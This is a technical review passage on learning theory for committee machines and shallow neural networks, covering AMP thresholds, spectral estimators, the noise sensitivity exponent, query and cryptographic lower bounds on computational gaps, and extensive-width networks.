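In a sign committee with K = 3, a label of +1 means that each unit voted +1 with probability 3/4. Each hidden-unit sum then averages 0.40, or −0.40 if the label is −1. The average of z₁ + z₂ + z₃ therefore depends on the label, so AMP finds the total vector in its first iteration. With only a tenth as many examples as inputs, the cosine between its estimate and the teacher's total vector is about 0.21.

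As with two hidden units, the average difference between units is zero for every label, so specialisation has to rely on squares such as (z₁ − z₂)².

For an odd number of units, the majority label gives no information about these squares either. Reversing the signs of all the hidden-unit sums reverses the label but leaves every product z₁z₂ unchanged, so the average product must be the same for both labels, which makes it zero. Without the total vector, the individual units would be as hard to learn as those of a parity machine. Once the student knows this vector, it can predict z₁ + z₂ + z₃. If the predicted total is large and positive but the label is −1, one sum is probably very large and the other two slightly negative. The differences between units must be large for this input, which AMP can use.

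Troiani and colleagues call such sequences a grand staircase, in which each learned direction can make further ones learnable. Their clearest example is the output z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃). The student can learn z₁ from the squared term at α ≈ 0.575. Once it has learned z₁, the second term becomes a two-unit parity machine, which is learnable above α = π²/4 ≈ 2.47. AMP runs with 500 inputs showed both steps at the predicted sample sizes.

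### Spectral methods

Troiani and colleagues proved that AMP escapes from an unstable state if it starts with a small amount of information about the teacher. In 2025, two groups removed the need for this information by using spectral methods, which calculate eigenvectors of a matrix built from the data.

Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models*, derived their spectral methods from AMP. Close to zero, an AMP iteration is nearly linear, so repeating it amounts to multiplying by the same matrix many times. This turns almost any starting point towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvector can also be calculated directly. In one version of the method, the eigenvalues due to chance fill a disc of radius √(α/α_c) in the complex plane, while the eigenvalue due to the teacher is at α/α_c. The teacher's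 eigenvalue lies outside the disc exactly when α exceeds α_c.

A second version uses a symmetric matrix. For the quadratic committee it is

Σμ (1 − 1/yμ) xμxμᵀ.

An output above 1 means the input has an unusually large component in the space spanned by the teacher's weight vectors. The matrix gives such inputs a positive weight and the others a negative one, so its largest eigenvalues belong to directions in that space. For K = 4, the threshold is two samples per input dimension. In a simulation with 10,000 input dimensions and six samples per dimension, four eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest, one for each hidden unit.

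The method recovers the space spanned by the four weight vectors but not the individual units. No method could identify the units, because rotating the weight vectors within this space leaves every output of a quadratic committee unchanged. Reaching the threshold for weak recovery therefore doesn't always make it possible to identify the hidden units.

Defilippis and colleagues derived the positions of the eigenvalues from state evolution and confirmed them in simulations, but left them as conjectures. Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli (2025), in *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models*, proved corresponding results for matrices of the form Σμ T(yμ) xμxμᵀ, where T is any bounded function of the output. They also found the T that needs the fewest examples to recover at least one direction. With this T, the spectral estimator has the same threshold as AMP whenever a table M built from a single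 direction attains the maximum in the stability test. The quadratic committee meets this condition, so K/2 is a proven threshold for an algorithm that starts with no information.

The methods of Defilippis and colleagues require that no direction is trivial. This holds for even hidden functions such as z² or |z|, but not for sign, tanh or ReLU. The theorems of Kovačević and colleagues allow all of these functions, but recovering one direction is a weak guarantee for sign, tanh and ReLU, because that direction can be the total vector.

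One can instead choose T to detect differences between units. Suppose that the output is the sum S of K sign votes, rather than only the majority. When |S| is large, most units agree and the differences between their sums tend to be small. The average of z₁z₂ given S is (2/π)(S² − K)/(K(K − 1)), and from this the theorems give a threshold of

α = π²K(K − 1)/8

for the differences. This is 2.5 samples per input for K = 2, 7.4 for K = 3 and 111 for K = 10. AMP needs fewer, about 4.3 for K = 3, because it also uses what it has learned about the total vector.

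### Unlearned units as noise

The threshold for sums of votes grows as K², while the one for quadratic units grows as K. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) traces such differences to the hidden function. The paper considers committees with the output

y = (1/√K) Σₖ σ(zₖ) + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian. We can scale and shift σ so that σ(z) has mean 0 and variance 1.

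For a student learning the first unit, the output is σ(z₁)/√K plus the contributions of K − 1 unknown units. For large K, the sum of these contributions is approximately Gaussian with variance 1. So even if the output has no added noise, learning the first unit is a noisy single-unit problem in which the signal has only 1/K of the noise's variance.

A shift of σ(z₁)/√K changes the probability of an output y only slightly, and we can expand the change in powers of the shift. If the actual noise is negligible, the information about z₁² is

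E[z₁² − 1 | y] ≈ Σ_β E[σ(z)^β (z² − 1)] He_β(y) / (β! K^(β/2)),

where the sum runs over β = 1, 2, 3, … and He_β is a polynomial of degree β whose square averages β!. Each further term is smaller by a factor of about √K. What matters is therefore the first term that isn't zero, and its number is the noise sensitivity exponent: the smallest β for which

E[σ(z)^β (z² − 1)] ≠ 0.

Squaring this term and averaging over y gives the stability threshold for even hidden functions,

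α_c ≈ β! K^β / (E[σ(z)^β (z² − 1)])².

For quadratic units the exponent is 1 and the expectation, after scaling, is √2, which again gives K/2.

The first term describes how a unit shifts the average output. If the exponent is 1, this shift depends on |z|. If the exponent is 2, the shift doesn't depend on |z|, but the spread of the outputs does. In that case the student has to detect a change of relative size 1/K rather than 1/√K, which takes about K times as many examples.

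### Values for common hidden functions

The exponent doesn't depend on the scale of σ, so the following values use the functions in their usual form.

| σ(z) | E[σ(z)(z² − 1)] | E[σ(z)²(z² − 1)] | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 2 | not needed | 1 |
| ReLU | 0.40 | not needed | 1 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 0 | 192 | 2 |
| tanh | 0 | 0.36 | 2 |
| sign | 0 | 0 | none |

For ReLU, the first expectation is the integral of (z³ − z) over positive z with Gaussian weight, which is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. For tanh it is zero because tanh is odd and z² − 1 is even. But the square of tanh is even and grows with |z|, so the spread of the output carries some information about z². A tanh unit contributes a number close to +1 or −1 when its weighted sum is large in magnitude, and a number closer to 0 when the sum is small.

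A sign unit always outputs +1 or −1, so every even power of its output is 1 for all z, and E[z² − 1] = 0. Every odd power is the sign function itself, for which the expectation is zero by symmetry. No β satisfies the definition, so the exponent is infinite.

AMP learns the individual units of a three-unit sign committee at α ≈ 4.3, so the threshold can be finite even when the exponent is infinite. The exponent measures the information the output gives about one unit when the student ignores all the others. A sum of votes also gives information about whether units agree, which the exponent leaves out. For even functions, the exponent omits no such information, because the output carries none about the product of two hidden-unit sums.

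A small change to the hidden function can also change the exponent abruptly. The function tanh(10z) is close to a sign function but still has exponent 2, with an expectation of 0.08 instead of 0.36. Adding a bias of 0.1 to every tanh unit, giving tanh(z + 0.1), breaks the odd symmetry and lowers the exponent to 1. A function needs careful tuning to have an exponent above 2. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* constructs functions with exponents of 3 and 4, but shows numerically that no even polynomial of degree below 20 has an exponent above 2.

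### How the gap grows with K

For even hidden functions with a finite exponent, the paper proves that AMP recovers the space spanned by the teacher's weight vectors once α exceeds a threshold of order K^β. The theorem takes N to infinity before K and, like the general stability theorem, assumes that AMP starts with a small amount of information about the teacher. Because an even function has no linear part, there is no plateau on which the student has learned only the total vector, and weak recovery and specialisation begin at the same sample size.

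The paper derives the rest non-rigorously, by expanding the replica-symmetric potential for large K under committee symmetry. In this calculation the statistical threshold is at most about K samples per input, whatever the exponent. The argument resembles counting equations and unknowns. If a student's weights differ from the teacher's by a small relative variance ε, being that close lowers the free entropy by about ½ ln(1/ε) per weight, while each noiseless real-valued output raises it by about the same amount. With more examples than weights, the free entropy therefore grows without limit as ε shrinks, which suggests that the examples determine the teacher exactly.

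If β is above 1, there is a gap between K and K^β. The paper proves a similar gap for a single unit with an even hidden function and strong output noise. If the signal has variance λ relative to the noise, the statistical threshold is of order 1/λ and the AMP threshold 1/λ^β. With λ = 0.01 and β = 2, these are 100 and 10,000 samples per input, up to constant factors. An exhaustive search needs fewer samples because it can compare the data with the complete output of each candidate. AMP starts with almost no overlap, so it depends on the weak information in z².

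Constant factors matter for committees of moderate size. For σ(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and negligible noise, the formula for α_c gives K²/32. This exceeds the statistical bound of K only for committees of more than 32 units, and the large-K formula is only approximate at that size. The exponent of 2 is therefore of little use for estimating how many samples efficient algorithms need for a committee of ten.

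Functions that are neither even nor linear have a plateau and are only partly understood. When the exponent is 1, AMP specialises at a sample size of order K. The expansion also gives the constant, which is the variance of the nonlinear part of σ divided by twice the variance of its quadratic part. For ReLU the constant is (π − 2)/2 ≈ 0.57 samples per weight, the same as Afanah and Rosenow's equilibrium result at T = 0. A student that ignored the total vector would need π − 1 ≈ 2.14 samples per weight, because the linear parts of the other units would add to the noise.

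A small quadratic part makes this constant large. The tanh units with a bias of 0.1 have exponent 1, but AMP needs about 21 samples per weight to specialise. For a committee of ten, this is 210 samples per input, which is more than K² = 100. The lower exponent reduces the number of samples needed only in larger committees.

When the exponent is above 1, the expansion shows that AMP remains unspecialised as long as α is much smaller than K^(3/2). The expansion neglects terms whose relative size is at most of order 1/√K. Their effect is multiplied by the number of samples per weight, α/K, so they could become important once α reaches K^(3/2). *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* suggests that this limit is probably too low and leaves open whether the true threshold is of order K^β, as it is for even functions. Answering this would require the next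 terms of the expansion.

For large K, with negligible noise and T chosen to detect differences between units, the spectral theorems of Kovačević and colleagues give a threshold of about 2.3K² samples per input for tanh. Efficient algorithms therefore need at most order K² samples per input, the amount the proposed formula predicts for an exponent of 2. For tanh, the open range is between K^(3/2) and K². The formula cannot hold for sign units, because the exponent is infinite while the spectral threshold is about 1.2K². A complete answer for functions with a linear part will have to include the information about agreement between units.

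| Hidden function, real-valued output | Statistical threshold | AMP needs more than | Known to be enough for an efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | at most order K | K/2 | K/2 |
| ReLU | at most order K | 0.57K | 0.57K |
| tanh | at most order K | order K^(3/2) | 2.3K² |

The table gives samples per input, and the values for ReLU and tanh depend on the large-K expansion.

These results don't transfer directly to the committee that Aubin and colleagues studied in 2018, which outputs only the majority label, one bit per example. A real-valued output can supply many more bits, so one sample per weight can be enough here instead of 7.65. The majority label also omits |S|, which gives AMP information about agreement between units, so the spectral threshold for sums of votes does not apply. The 2018 result that AMP stays unspecialised when α is much smaller than K² was derived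 separately for the majority label.

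## Testing whether the gap is a real limit

For a large committee with Gaussian weights, 7.65 samples per weight are enough to identify the hidden units, but AMP needs a number that grows at least as fast as K. The weakest claim about this gap is that AMP fails, which follows from state evolution and the large-K expansion. A stronger claim is that every algorithm in some broad class fails, and theorems exist for two such classes. The strongest is that every polynomial-time algorithm fails. Nobody has proved this, although Aubin and colleagues described their result as "strongly suggesting that no efficient algorithm exists for those cases".

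### What AMP's optimality covers

*The estimation error of general first order methods* (Celentano, Montanari and Wu, 2020) defines a class of algorithms that work with lists of numbers, some with one entry per input and others with one entry per example. These algorithms may apply a fixed continuous function to each row of the lists and multiply a list by the data matrix or its transpose. Gradient descent on a single unit belongs to this class. It multiplies the data matrix by the current weights to get the weighted sums, compares each sum with its label, and multiplies the resulting errors by the transpose to get the gradient. Momentum and mirror descent also belong, because they only add functions of earlier lists.

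For Gaussian inputs and a fixed ratio P/N, Celentano and colleagues proved that no algorithm in this class estimates the weights better than AMP after the same number of iterations. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Statistically Optimal First Order Algorithms*, gave a simpler proof:

1. Rewrite the algorithm as a version of AMP followed by some post-processing. This is possible because AMP's self-influence correction is a known combination of earlier lists, which one can add or remove at will.
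2. Recombine the estimates so that each contains only new information. The estimate from step s then has the form aₛθ + zₛ, where θ is the teacher's weight vector and the zₛ behave like independent Gaussian noise.
3. Combine these noisy copies of θ into a single copy whose signal-to-noise ratio is Σ aₛ². The functions that make this sum as large as possible are the posterior averages that AMP uses.

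Montanari and Wu also compared algorithms on phase retrieval, where the label is the square of a single weighted sum. With 400 inputs, 600 or 1,000 examples and the same starting point for every method, AMP reached the theoretical bound within ten iterations. Gradient descent stayed well below it, even with the best step size they could find. The prox-linear algorithm, which lies outside the class and solves a complete optimisation problem in each iteration, came close to the bound with 1,000 examples. Its ten iterations took 59 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for AMP.

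The theorem has two limitations for committees. First, it fixes the number of iterations while N goes to infinity, so it does not cover algorithms that take ln N or N steps, such as gradient descent on one example at a time. Running AMP for longer should not help a large committee, since a small specialised overlap shrinks with every iteration, but that argument does not cover other first-order methods. Second, the theorem of Celentano and colleagues for labelled examples covers only one weight vector. Troiani and colleagues apply it to several, and the proof seems to carry over if each list becomes a table with K columns.

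With this extension, no first-order method can specialise in a fixed number of iterations where AMP can't. This doesn't rule out specialisation by methods that solve systems of equations, decompose tensors or search exhaustively.

### Learning only from averages

Statistical-query algorithms, another broad class, learn from averages rather than individual examples. The algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) of the input and the label and receives its average over all inputs, with an error of at most τ. An average over P real examples has an error of about 1/√P, so τ = 0.003 corresponds to roughly 100,000 examples.

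In a correlational query, φ is a function of the input multiplied by the label. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, point out that gradient descent on the squared error needs only such queries. If h(x) is the student's output, the gradient of (h − y)² is 2h∇h − 2y∇h, and the average of the first term does not depend on the teacher. For ±1 labels, correlational queries are as powerful as any others, because every function of x and y has the form a(x) + b(x)y and the algorithm can calculate the average of a(x) without labels.

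To prove a lower bound on the number of queries, we look for a large set of M possible teachers whose outputs are uncorrelated. A query function of mean square 1 can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them, just as a vector of length 1 can't have large components along many perpendicular axes. If the answer to every query is 0, each answer rules out at most 1/τ² teachers, so the algorithm needs about Mτ² queries to find the right one.

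Goel and colleagues construct such teachers by choosing k of the N inputs and giving the network one hidden unit for each of the 2ᵏ patterns of signs on these inputs. A unit's first-layer weights are the signs in its pattern, and its second-layer weight is the product of those signs. Flipping the sign of any chosen input flips the sign of the output. Two teachers that use different sets of k inputs are uncorrelated, because flipping an input that only one of them uses reverses that teacher's output and leaves the other's unchanged.

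Their theorems are about ReLU and sigmoid units, but the argument also works for sign units when k is odd. A negative second-layer weight is then equivalent to reversing the unit's weight vector, and half of the units are duplicates. For k = 3, this leaves a committee of four units with weight vectors

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 1).

The votes tie on 65% of inputs. On the other 35%, the majority is always the opposite of the sign of x₁x₂x₃. If a coin toss decides the ties, the labels are a noisy parity of three inputs. A parity of k = 5 inputs needs 16 units, and with N = 1,000 there are about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose the five inputs. At a tolerance of 0.003, finding the right five takes roughly 80 million queries. In general, the number of queries grows like N to a power proportional to ln K.

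In *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020) raised this power to order K. They used about K ReLU units to build a function of two weighted sums of the inputs, chose it so that its low-order moments all vanish, and placed it in a random plane of the input space. Two random planes are nearly perpendicular, and the correlation between the corresponding functions is roughly the K-th power of a small number. An algorithm therefore needs either extremely accurate answers to its queries or a number of queries exponential in a power of N.

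Both results for real-valued outputs apply only to correlational queries. Queries that first transform the label can be much more powerful in that setting. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) proves bounds that hold for all statistical queries, but for ReLU networks with an additional hidden layer.

### Why a random teacher may be easier

These bounds show that every query algorithm fails on some teacher, but not that it fails on most. Such a teacher can be unusual, as the four-unit committee above shows. Its weight vectors add up to zero, so there is no total vector to find, and any two of them have an overlap of −1/3. In a random teacher with 1,000 inputs, the overlaps are typically about 0.03, and AMP detects the total vector in its first iteration.

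Goel and colleagues note that the known efficient algorithms for Gaussian inputs assume nearly perpendicular hidden weight vectors, positive second-layer weights, or both. Their lower bounds show why such assumptions are necessary. A random committee with few hidden units satisfies both assumptions.

Positive second-layer weights are especially useful with ReLU units. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues averages y(xxᵀ − I) over the examples and takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These span approximately the same space as the teacher's weight vectors, so the algorithm can find a good student by searching only this small space. It needs a number of examples nearly proportional to N, and the weight vectors need not be perpendicular. It fails for a sign committee with odd K because the average of y(xxᵀ − I) is then zero by symmetry.

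The query bounds are also too coarse to resolve this gap, because they distinguish only between powers of N. For targets with one weight vector, for instance, *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) gives a bound of order N^(κ/2) samples when κ is at least 2, where κ is the lowest degree at which a polynomial in the weighted sum carries information about the label. For κ = 3, this is N^(3/2). But when K is fixed, 7.65K and K² samples per input both give a total proportional to N, and a bound with an unspecified constant cannot separate them.

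*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* suggests a finer query bound, which would grow as λ^(−β)N^(κ/2) for a single unit with signal-to-noise ratio λ, where β is the noise sensitivity exponent. In a committee, the other units act as noise and λ is about 1/K, so for even hidden functions this bound would reproduce AMP's threshold of order K^β N. The paper leaves the proof to future work. Even if the bound is correct, it would not cover sign units, whose exponent is infinite.

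### What would rule out every efficient algorithm

An unconditional proof that the gap is real would also settle whether P equals NP. In the two-unit committee with binary weights, 1.54 samples per input are enough to determine the teacher, but AMP needs 1.99 to recover it. Anyone can check quickly whether a proposed student fits all the examples, so if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a student that fits, and between these two thresholds that student would be the teacher. Proving that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover the teacher there would therefore prove P ≠ NP. Goel and colleagues cite a result that stochastic gradient descent can imitate any polynomial-time learner, so an unconditional lower bound for it would have the same consequence.

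Computer scientists instead use reductions, which show that a fast learning algorithm would solve another problem they believe is hard. Goel and colleagues describe how to encode the ciphertexts of a public-key cryptosystem as a training set whose labels come from a simple network, so that a successful learner could break the encryption. Klivans and Sherstov did this in 2009 for intersections of half-spaces, which give the label +1 only when every unit votes +1. A committee can represent an intersection of K half-spaces by adding K − 1 units that always vote −1, which is possible when one input is constant. Learning committees from arbitrary inputs is therefore at least as hard as learning these intersections.

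Such reductions construct the inputs as well as the teacher, so the hardness they prove may not hold for other inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues mention that learning a sum of two ReLU units is NP-hard for arbitrary inputs, but their algorithm learns it in polynomial time when the inputs are Gaussian.

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) gives a reduction with Gaussian inputs from continuous learning with errors, the cryptographic problem of finding a hidden direction from slightly noisy values of a weighted sum, recorded only up to multiples of a fixed period. The paper first shows that learning a single unit with a periodic output is hard. It then extends this to ordinary networks with one hidden layer, since many ReLU units with parallel weight vectors and different thresholds can add up to a wave. The result needs Gaussian noise on the labels, but only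 with a variance that shrinks as a power of N. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* shows cryptographic hardness for noiseless labels when the network has a second hidden layer.

A committee with random weights has neither thresholds nor parallel weight vectors, so none of these reductions applies to it. The evidence that the gap limits all efficient algorithms is mainly how AMP compares with other methods. Aubin and colleagues observed in 2018 that AMP had the lowest known error in every comparable model studied until then, and that gradient-based, spectral and semidefinite-programming methods did no better. The results from 2025 and 2026 in the previous section also fit this pattern. The new spectral methods match AMP's threshold in some models, but none beats AMP on a committee that outputs the majority label.

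### Three ways around AMP

Other problems have efficient algorithms that succeed where AMP and statistical queries fail. The best-known example is learning a parity, where the label is the product of an unknown subset of ±1 inputs. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, the product becomes a sum modulo 2, and each example gives one linear equation for the unknown subset. Gaussian elimination can then find the subset from little more than N examples. As Troiani and colleagues note, this works only without noise, since even one wrong label can spoil the solution.

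In the four-unit committee, elimination works if ties produce the label 0. Each nonzero label then gives an exact equation for the three relevant inputs, and with N = 1,000 about 2,900 examples supply enough equations. If a coin toss decides the ties, about a third of the equations are wrong and elimination fails. A random teacher gives no such equations, because a majority vote is not a sum modulo 2 and the votes depend on unknown weights. A parity machine with random weights doesn't give them either.

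Lattice methods use the many digits of an exact real-valued label. If a single unit has binary weights w and its label is |w·x|, then the label is, up to sign, a sum of the inputs with coefficients +1 and −1. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm can find such a relation from a single example in polynomial time if the inputs and label are known to about N² binary digits.

The method should also work for a noiseless ReLU committee with binary weights. Its output, suitably scaled, is a sum of the inputs with integer coefficients between −K and K. Each coefficient is the sum of the corresponding weights of the units active on that example, so comparing examples with different active units reveals the individual weight vectors. The number of examples need not grow with N, whereas AMP needs a number proportional to N. The method has little practical use, because an ordinary floating-point number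 has only 53 binary digits and a tiny amount of noise corrupts the later ones. A sign output has no such digits, so each label gives an inequality instead of an equation, and no lattice method is known for that case.

Tensor methods are the most relevant to sign committees, because they tolerate noise and need no exact equations. They average the product of the label and three input components, xᵢxⱼxₖ. For a random sign committee, this gives a three-dimensional table that is the sum of one term per hidden unit and one for the total vector. Unlike a matrix, such a table generally has only one decomposition of this kind, so the decomposition identifies the individual units.

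The table has about N³ entries, each with an error of about 1/√P, while for large K each unit's term has a strength of only about 0.64/√K. Comparing this strength with the size of the noise suggests that the method needs of the order of KN^(3/2) examples, or √N per weight. With that many examples, learning the hidden units should be possible in polynomial time, so the claim of hardness can apply only to smaller training sets. But when K stays fixed and N grows, √N eventually exceeds K, so tensor methods do not show whether the gap closes earlier, at around K examples per weight.

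### Whether a larger student would help

Aubin and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that a student with more hidden units than the teacher would not achieve a lower error than AMP. The optimality theorem supports this for gradient descent on a fixed training set. Each step of training a student with K′ hidden units multiplies the data matrix by K′ weight vectors and its transpose by K′ lists of errors, so the training is still a first-order method if K′ and the number of steps stay fixed as N grows. If the same extension of the theorem to several weight vectors holds, such a student can't specialise where AMP can't.

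The larger student may have a lower error than an ordinary unspecialised committee, because the random parts of its weight vectors average out. But this averaging can reduce the error only to 0.206, which AMP's rounded prediction already reaches. An error below 0.206 would require information about the differences between the teacher's units.

Goel and colleagues' lower bounds also hold for any student of polynomial size. Gradient descent on the squared error fails on their hard teachers if it takes polynomially many steps and its gradients are accurate only up to the tolerance. For random teachers, the earlier results on online learning are similar, since larger students did not leave the plateau sooner.

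The conjecture remains open for students whose width or training time grows with N. An experiment could train students with K, 2K and 10K hidden units on the same majority labels, at a sample size above the statistical transition but well below K² samples per input. If any student's error on new inputs were clearly below 0.206 and stayed below it as N increased, that would be evidence against the conjecture.

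### Checklist for a claimed gap

1. Find out which algorithms the evidence covers. A failure of gradient descent may only reflect a bad step size, and a theorem about first-order methods does not exclude tensor methods.
2. Check whether the teacher is random or specially constructed. For a constructed teacher, look at whether its weight vectors add up to zero or are nearly parallel.
3. Write both thresholds as numbers of examples, with their dependence on N and K. If they differ only by a constant, a bound that ignores constants says nothing about the gap.
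4. Put in the actual values of N and K. An unknown constant can close the gap in a committee of ten units.
5. Start the algorithm with a small overlap with each teacher unit, such as 0.05, and repeat with larger N. If the overlap grows, the algorithm may only need more time from a random start. If it shrinks, the poor state is stable.
6. Flip 1% of the labels. If an algorithm closes the gap only when every label is exact, the gap may still be real for noisy data.
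7. Compare the same kind of error on both sides. Half the mean-square error and the probability of a wrong label can differ for the same predictor.

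## Hidden layers as wide as the input

The calculations so far keep K fixed while N goes to infinity, and make K large only afterwards. They suit a committee with 10 hidden units and 1,000 inputs, but practical networks often have hidden layers about as wide as their input. If K grows in proportion to N, the number of weights grows as N², and the number of examples must too.

The replica calculation relies on having far fewer overlaps than weights. A network with N = 1,000 inputs and K = 10 hidden units has 100 student-teacher overlaps for 10,000 weights, but one with N = 150 and K = 75 has 5,625 overlaps for 11,250 weights, only a twofold reduction. Committee symmetry doesn't fully solve this problem, because the off-diagonal overlaps still fluctuate by about 1/√N, and there are so many of them that their combined effect can matter.

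For a long time only special cases were solvable, such as wide networks with quadratic units. In January 2025, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, proposed an approximate theory for general hidden functions. They improved it in May in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, and in October extended it to deeper networks in *Statistical physics of deep learning*. The output of their network with one hidden layer is

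y = (1/√K) Σₖ vₖ σ(wₖ·x/√N) + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with variance Δ. If every vₖ is 1, this is a soft committee machine. The theory also allows unequal second-layer weights. Since there are only K of them, it makes no difference to the optimal error whether the student knows them.

### What the student can learn without finding the units

As in the analysis of soft committees, the theory splits the hidden function into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, which are multiples of the Hermite polynomials h, h² − 1, h³ − 3h and their successors. Each part of the output depends on the weights through a different table of numbers. For N = 150, these tables have the following sizes:

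| Part of the output | What determines it | Numbers to learn | Variance, tanh(2h) unit | Variance, ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Total vector, Σ vₖwₖ | 150 | 0.532 | 0.250 |
| Quadratic | N × N table, Σ vₖwₖwₖᵀ | 11,325 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Cubic and higher | Tables with three or more indices | At least 573,800 | 0.103 | 0.011 |

With a number of examples proportional to N², the student learns the linear part perfectly and the quadratic part to some extent. The cubic table has on the order of N³ entries, too many to learn one by one from this many examples. But the KN weights determine all the tables, so a student that finds the individual units also learns the cubic and higher parts. Until then, those parts act as additional noise.

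The overlaps show the same division. The part of degree ℓ contributes to the correlation between the student's and the teacher's outputs in proportion to

(1/K) Σₖₗ vₖ vₗ ρₖₗ^ℓ,

where ρₖₗ is the overlap between student unit k and teacher unit l. If the units are unrelated, each ρₖₗ² is about 1/N. In a committee, the K² squares then add up to K/N after division by K, which does not vanish as N grows. For ℓ = 3 and above, the off-diagonal entries contribute practically nothing. The whole table therefore reduces to one number for the quadratic part and one overlap Q between matching units. If the second-layer weights differ, there is a separate Q for each value of v.

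The difficult step is counting the students with given values of these numbers. Fixing the quadratic overlap imposes a fourth-degree condition on the weights, which the usual methods can't handle. Barbier and colleagues instead treat the quadratic tables as the unknowns. They replace the true distribution of these tables with a simpler one, built from Gaussian weights and adjusted so that the tables of two students have the correct average correlation. They then have to recover a large random matrix from a noisy copy, a problem whose solution uses a known integral over all rotations.

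The January version used separate free entropy formulas for unspecialised and specialised students, and put the transition where the specialised free entropy became larger. In the October paper, Barbier and colleagues compared this approach with the unified formula and found that the January approach places the transition later than simulations do.

### The two branches of the learning curve

The equations have an unspecialised solution with Q = 0, known in the papers as the universal branch. Its error depends only on the mean and variance of the teacher's weights, so binary and Gaussian weights give the same curve. On the specialised branch, Q is positive and the error depends on the full distribution of the weights. As in narrower committees, the branch with the higher free entropy gives the optimal error, and the other can be metastable.

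For ReLU units, the error on the universal branch falls slowly as the student learns more of the quadratic table. Odd functions such as tanh have no quadratic part. The student learns their linear part from far fewer than N² examples and then has nothing more to learn until it can learn the individual units, so the error stays constant and then drops suddenly.

Without a quadratic part, the matrix integral also disappears. With Gaussian weights and equal second-layer weights, the free entropy per weight becomes, up to a constant,

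½[Q + ln(1 − Q)] − (α̃/2) ln(Δ + g(1) − g(Q)),

where g(Q) is the sum of the variances of the cubic and higher parts, each multiplied by the matching power of Q. The error, not counting the label noise, is g(1) − g(Q).

For tanh(2h) units and Δ = 0.1, this formula gives an error of 0.103 up to about 3.5 samples per weight. At that point, Q jumps from 0 to about 0.83 and the error falls to 0.055. In a network with N = 150 and K = 75, this happens at roughly 39,500 examples. The jump has the same cause as in the large sign committee: for small Q, the penalty for specialising is quadratic in Q and the gain is only cubic.

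### When narrow and wide committees agree

The ratio K/N doesn't appear in this free entropy. Taking N to infinity first and K afterwards gives the same function, so for hidden functions without a quadratic part, the two limits give the same results when the amount of data is measured in samples per weight.

Sign units have no quadratic part either. If the label is their majority vote, the wide theory gives the same free entropy that led to the transition at 7.65 samples per weight. A committee with N = 150 and K = 75 should therefore have its transition at the same ratio, or about 86,000 examples, with the same plateau before it.

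ReLU units behave differently because, with equal second-layer weights, rotating a student's K weight vectors among themselves leaves the quadratic table unchanged, as in a quadratic committee. These rotations have K(K − 1)/2 free parameters. For K = 10 and N = 1,000, there are 45 such parameters and 10,000 weights, so restricting the student to the rotation closest to the teacher barely reduces its entropy. For K = 75 and N = 150, there are 2,775, about a quarter of the number of weights. The student can then learn much of the quadratic table while its units remain unrelated to the teacher's, and specialising reduces its entropy appreciably. The continuous ReLU transition at 0.57 samples per weight in narrow noiseless committees therefore doesn't carry over to this limit.

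If the units are purely quadratic and the weights Gaussian, the student never specialises, as in narrow committees. Binary weights, by contrast, allow only certain rotations, because most rotations turn ±1 weights into other numbers.

### Starting near the teacher and starting from random weights

In May 2025, Barbier and colleagues tested the theory on networks with N = 150, K = 75, Gaussian first-layer weights and Δ = 0.1, averaging over ten teachers and training sets. They drew students with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to make long moves through weight space. With equal second-layer weights, runs started from the teacher's weights followed the specialised branch for both ReLU and tanh(2h) units. When started from random weights, the tanh runs still reached the specialised branch, but the ReLU runs stayed on the universal one.

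The October experiments suggest that the tanh network was small enough to escape the plateau, so its result may not be evidence against a computational gap. Barbier and colleagues tracked the error over time for several values of N, using tanh committees with five samples per weight and ReLU networks with four different second-layer weights and six samples per weight. In both cases, the error quickly fell to the universal value, stalled there, and only later moved towards the specialised value. The time to leave the plateau grew exponentially with N. Since each hidden unit has N weights, this would fit units crossing the barrier one at a time or in small groups. If all of them had to cross together, one would expect the time to be exponential in N².

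Adam, a version of gradient descent, showed the same pattern at ten samples per weight and very low noise (Δ = 0.0001). Its error plateaued at twice the universal error for ReLU units and close to the universal error for tanh units. The factor of two is the usual ratio between the error of a Gibbs student and that of the average prediction. For tanh, the unspecialised network acts like a linear model, which Adam apparently fits about as well as averaging would.

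Aubin and colleagues conjectured that adding hidden units would not let a student beat AMP. The October paper also tried larger students, using a teacher with 100 ReLU units and 200 inputs, and eight training examples per teacher weight. Averaging s sampled networks should give (s + 1)/s times the universal error. A student with 500 units had 1.2 times the universal error, as expected from an average of five networks. The extra units therefore removed some of the random error, but no student came near the specialised value. This supports the conjecture in a similar setting, though the labels were real numbers instead of majority votes.

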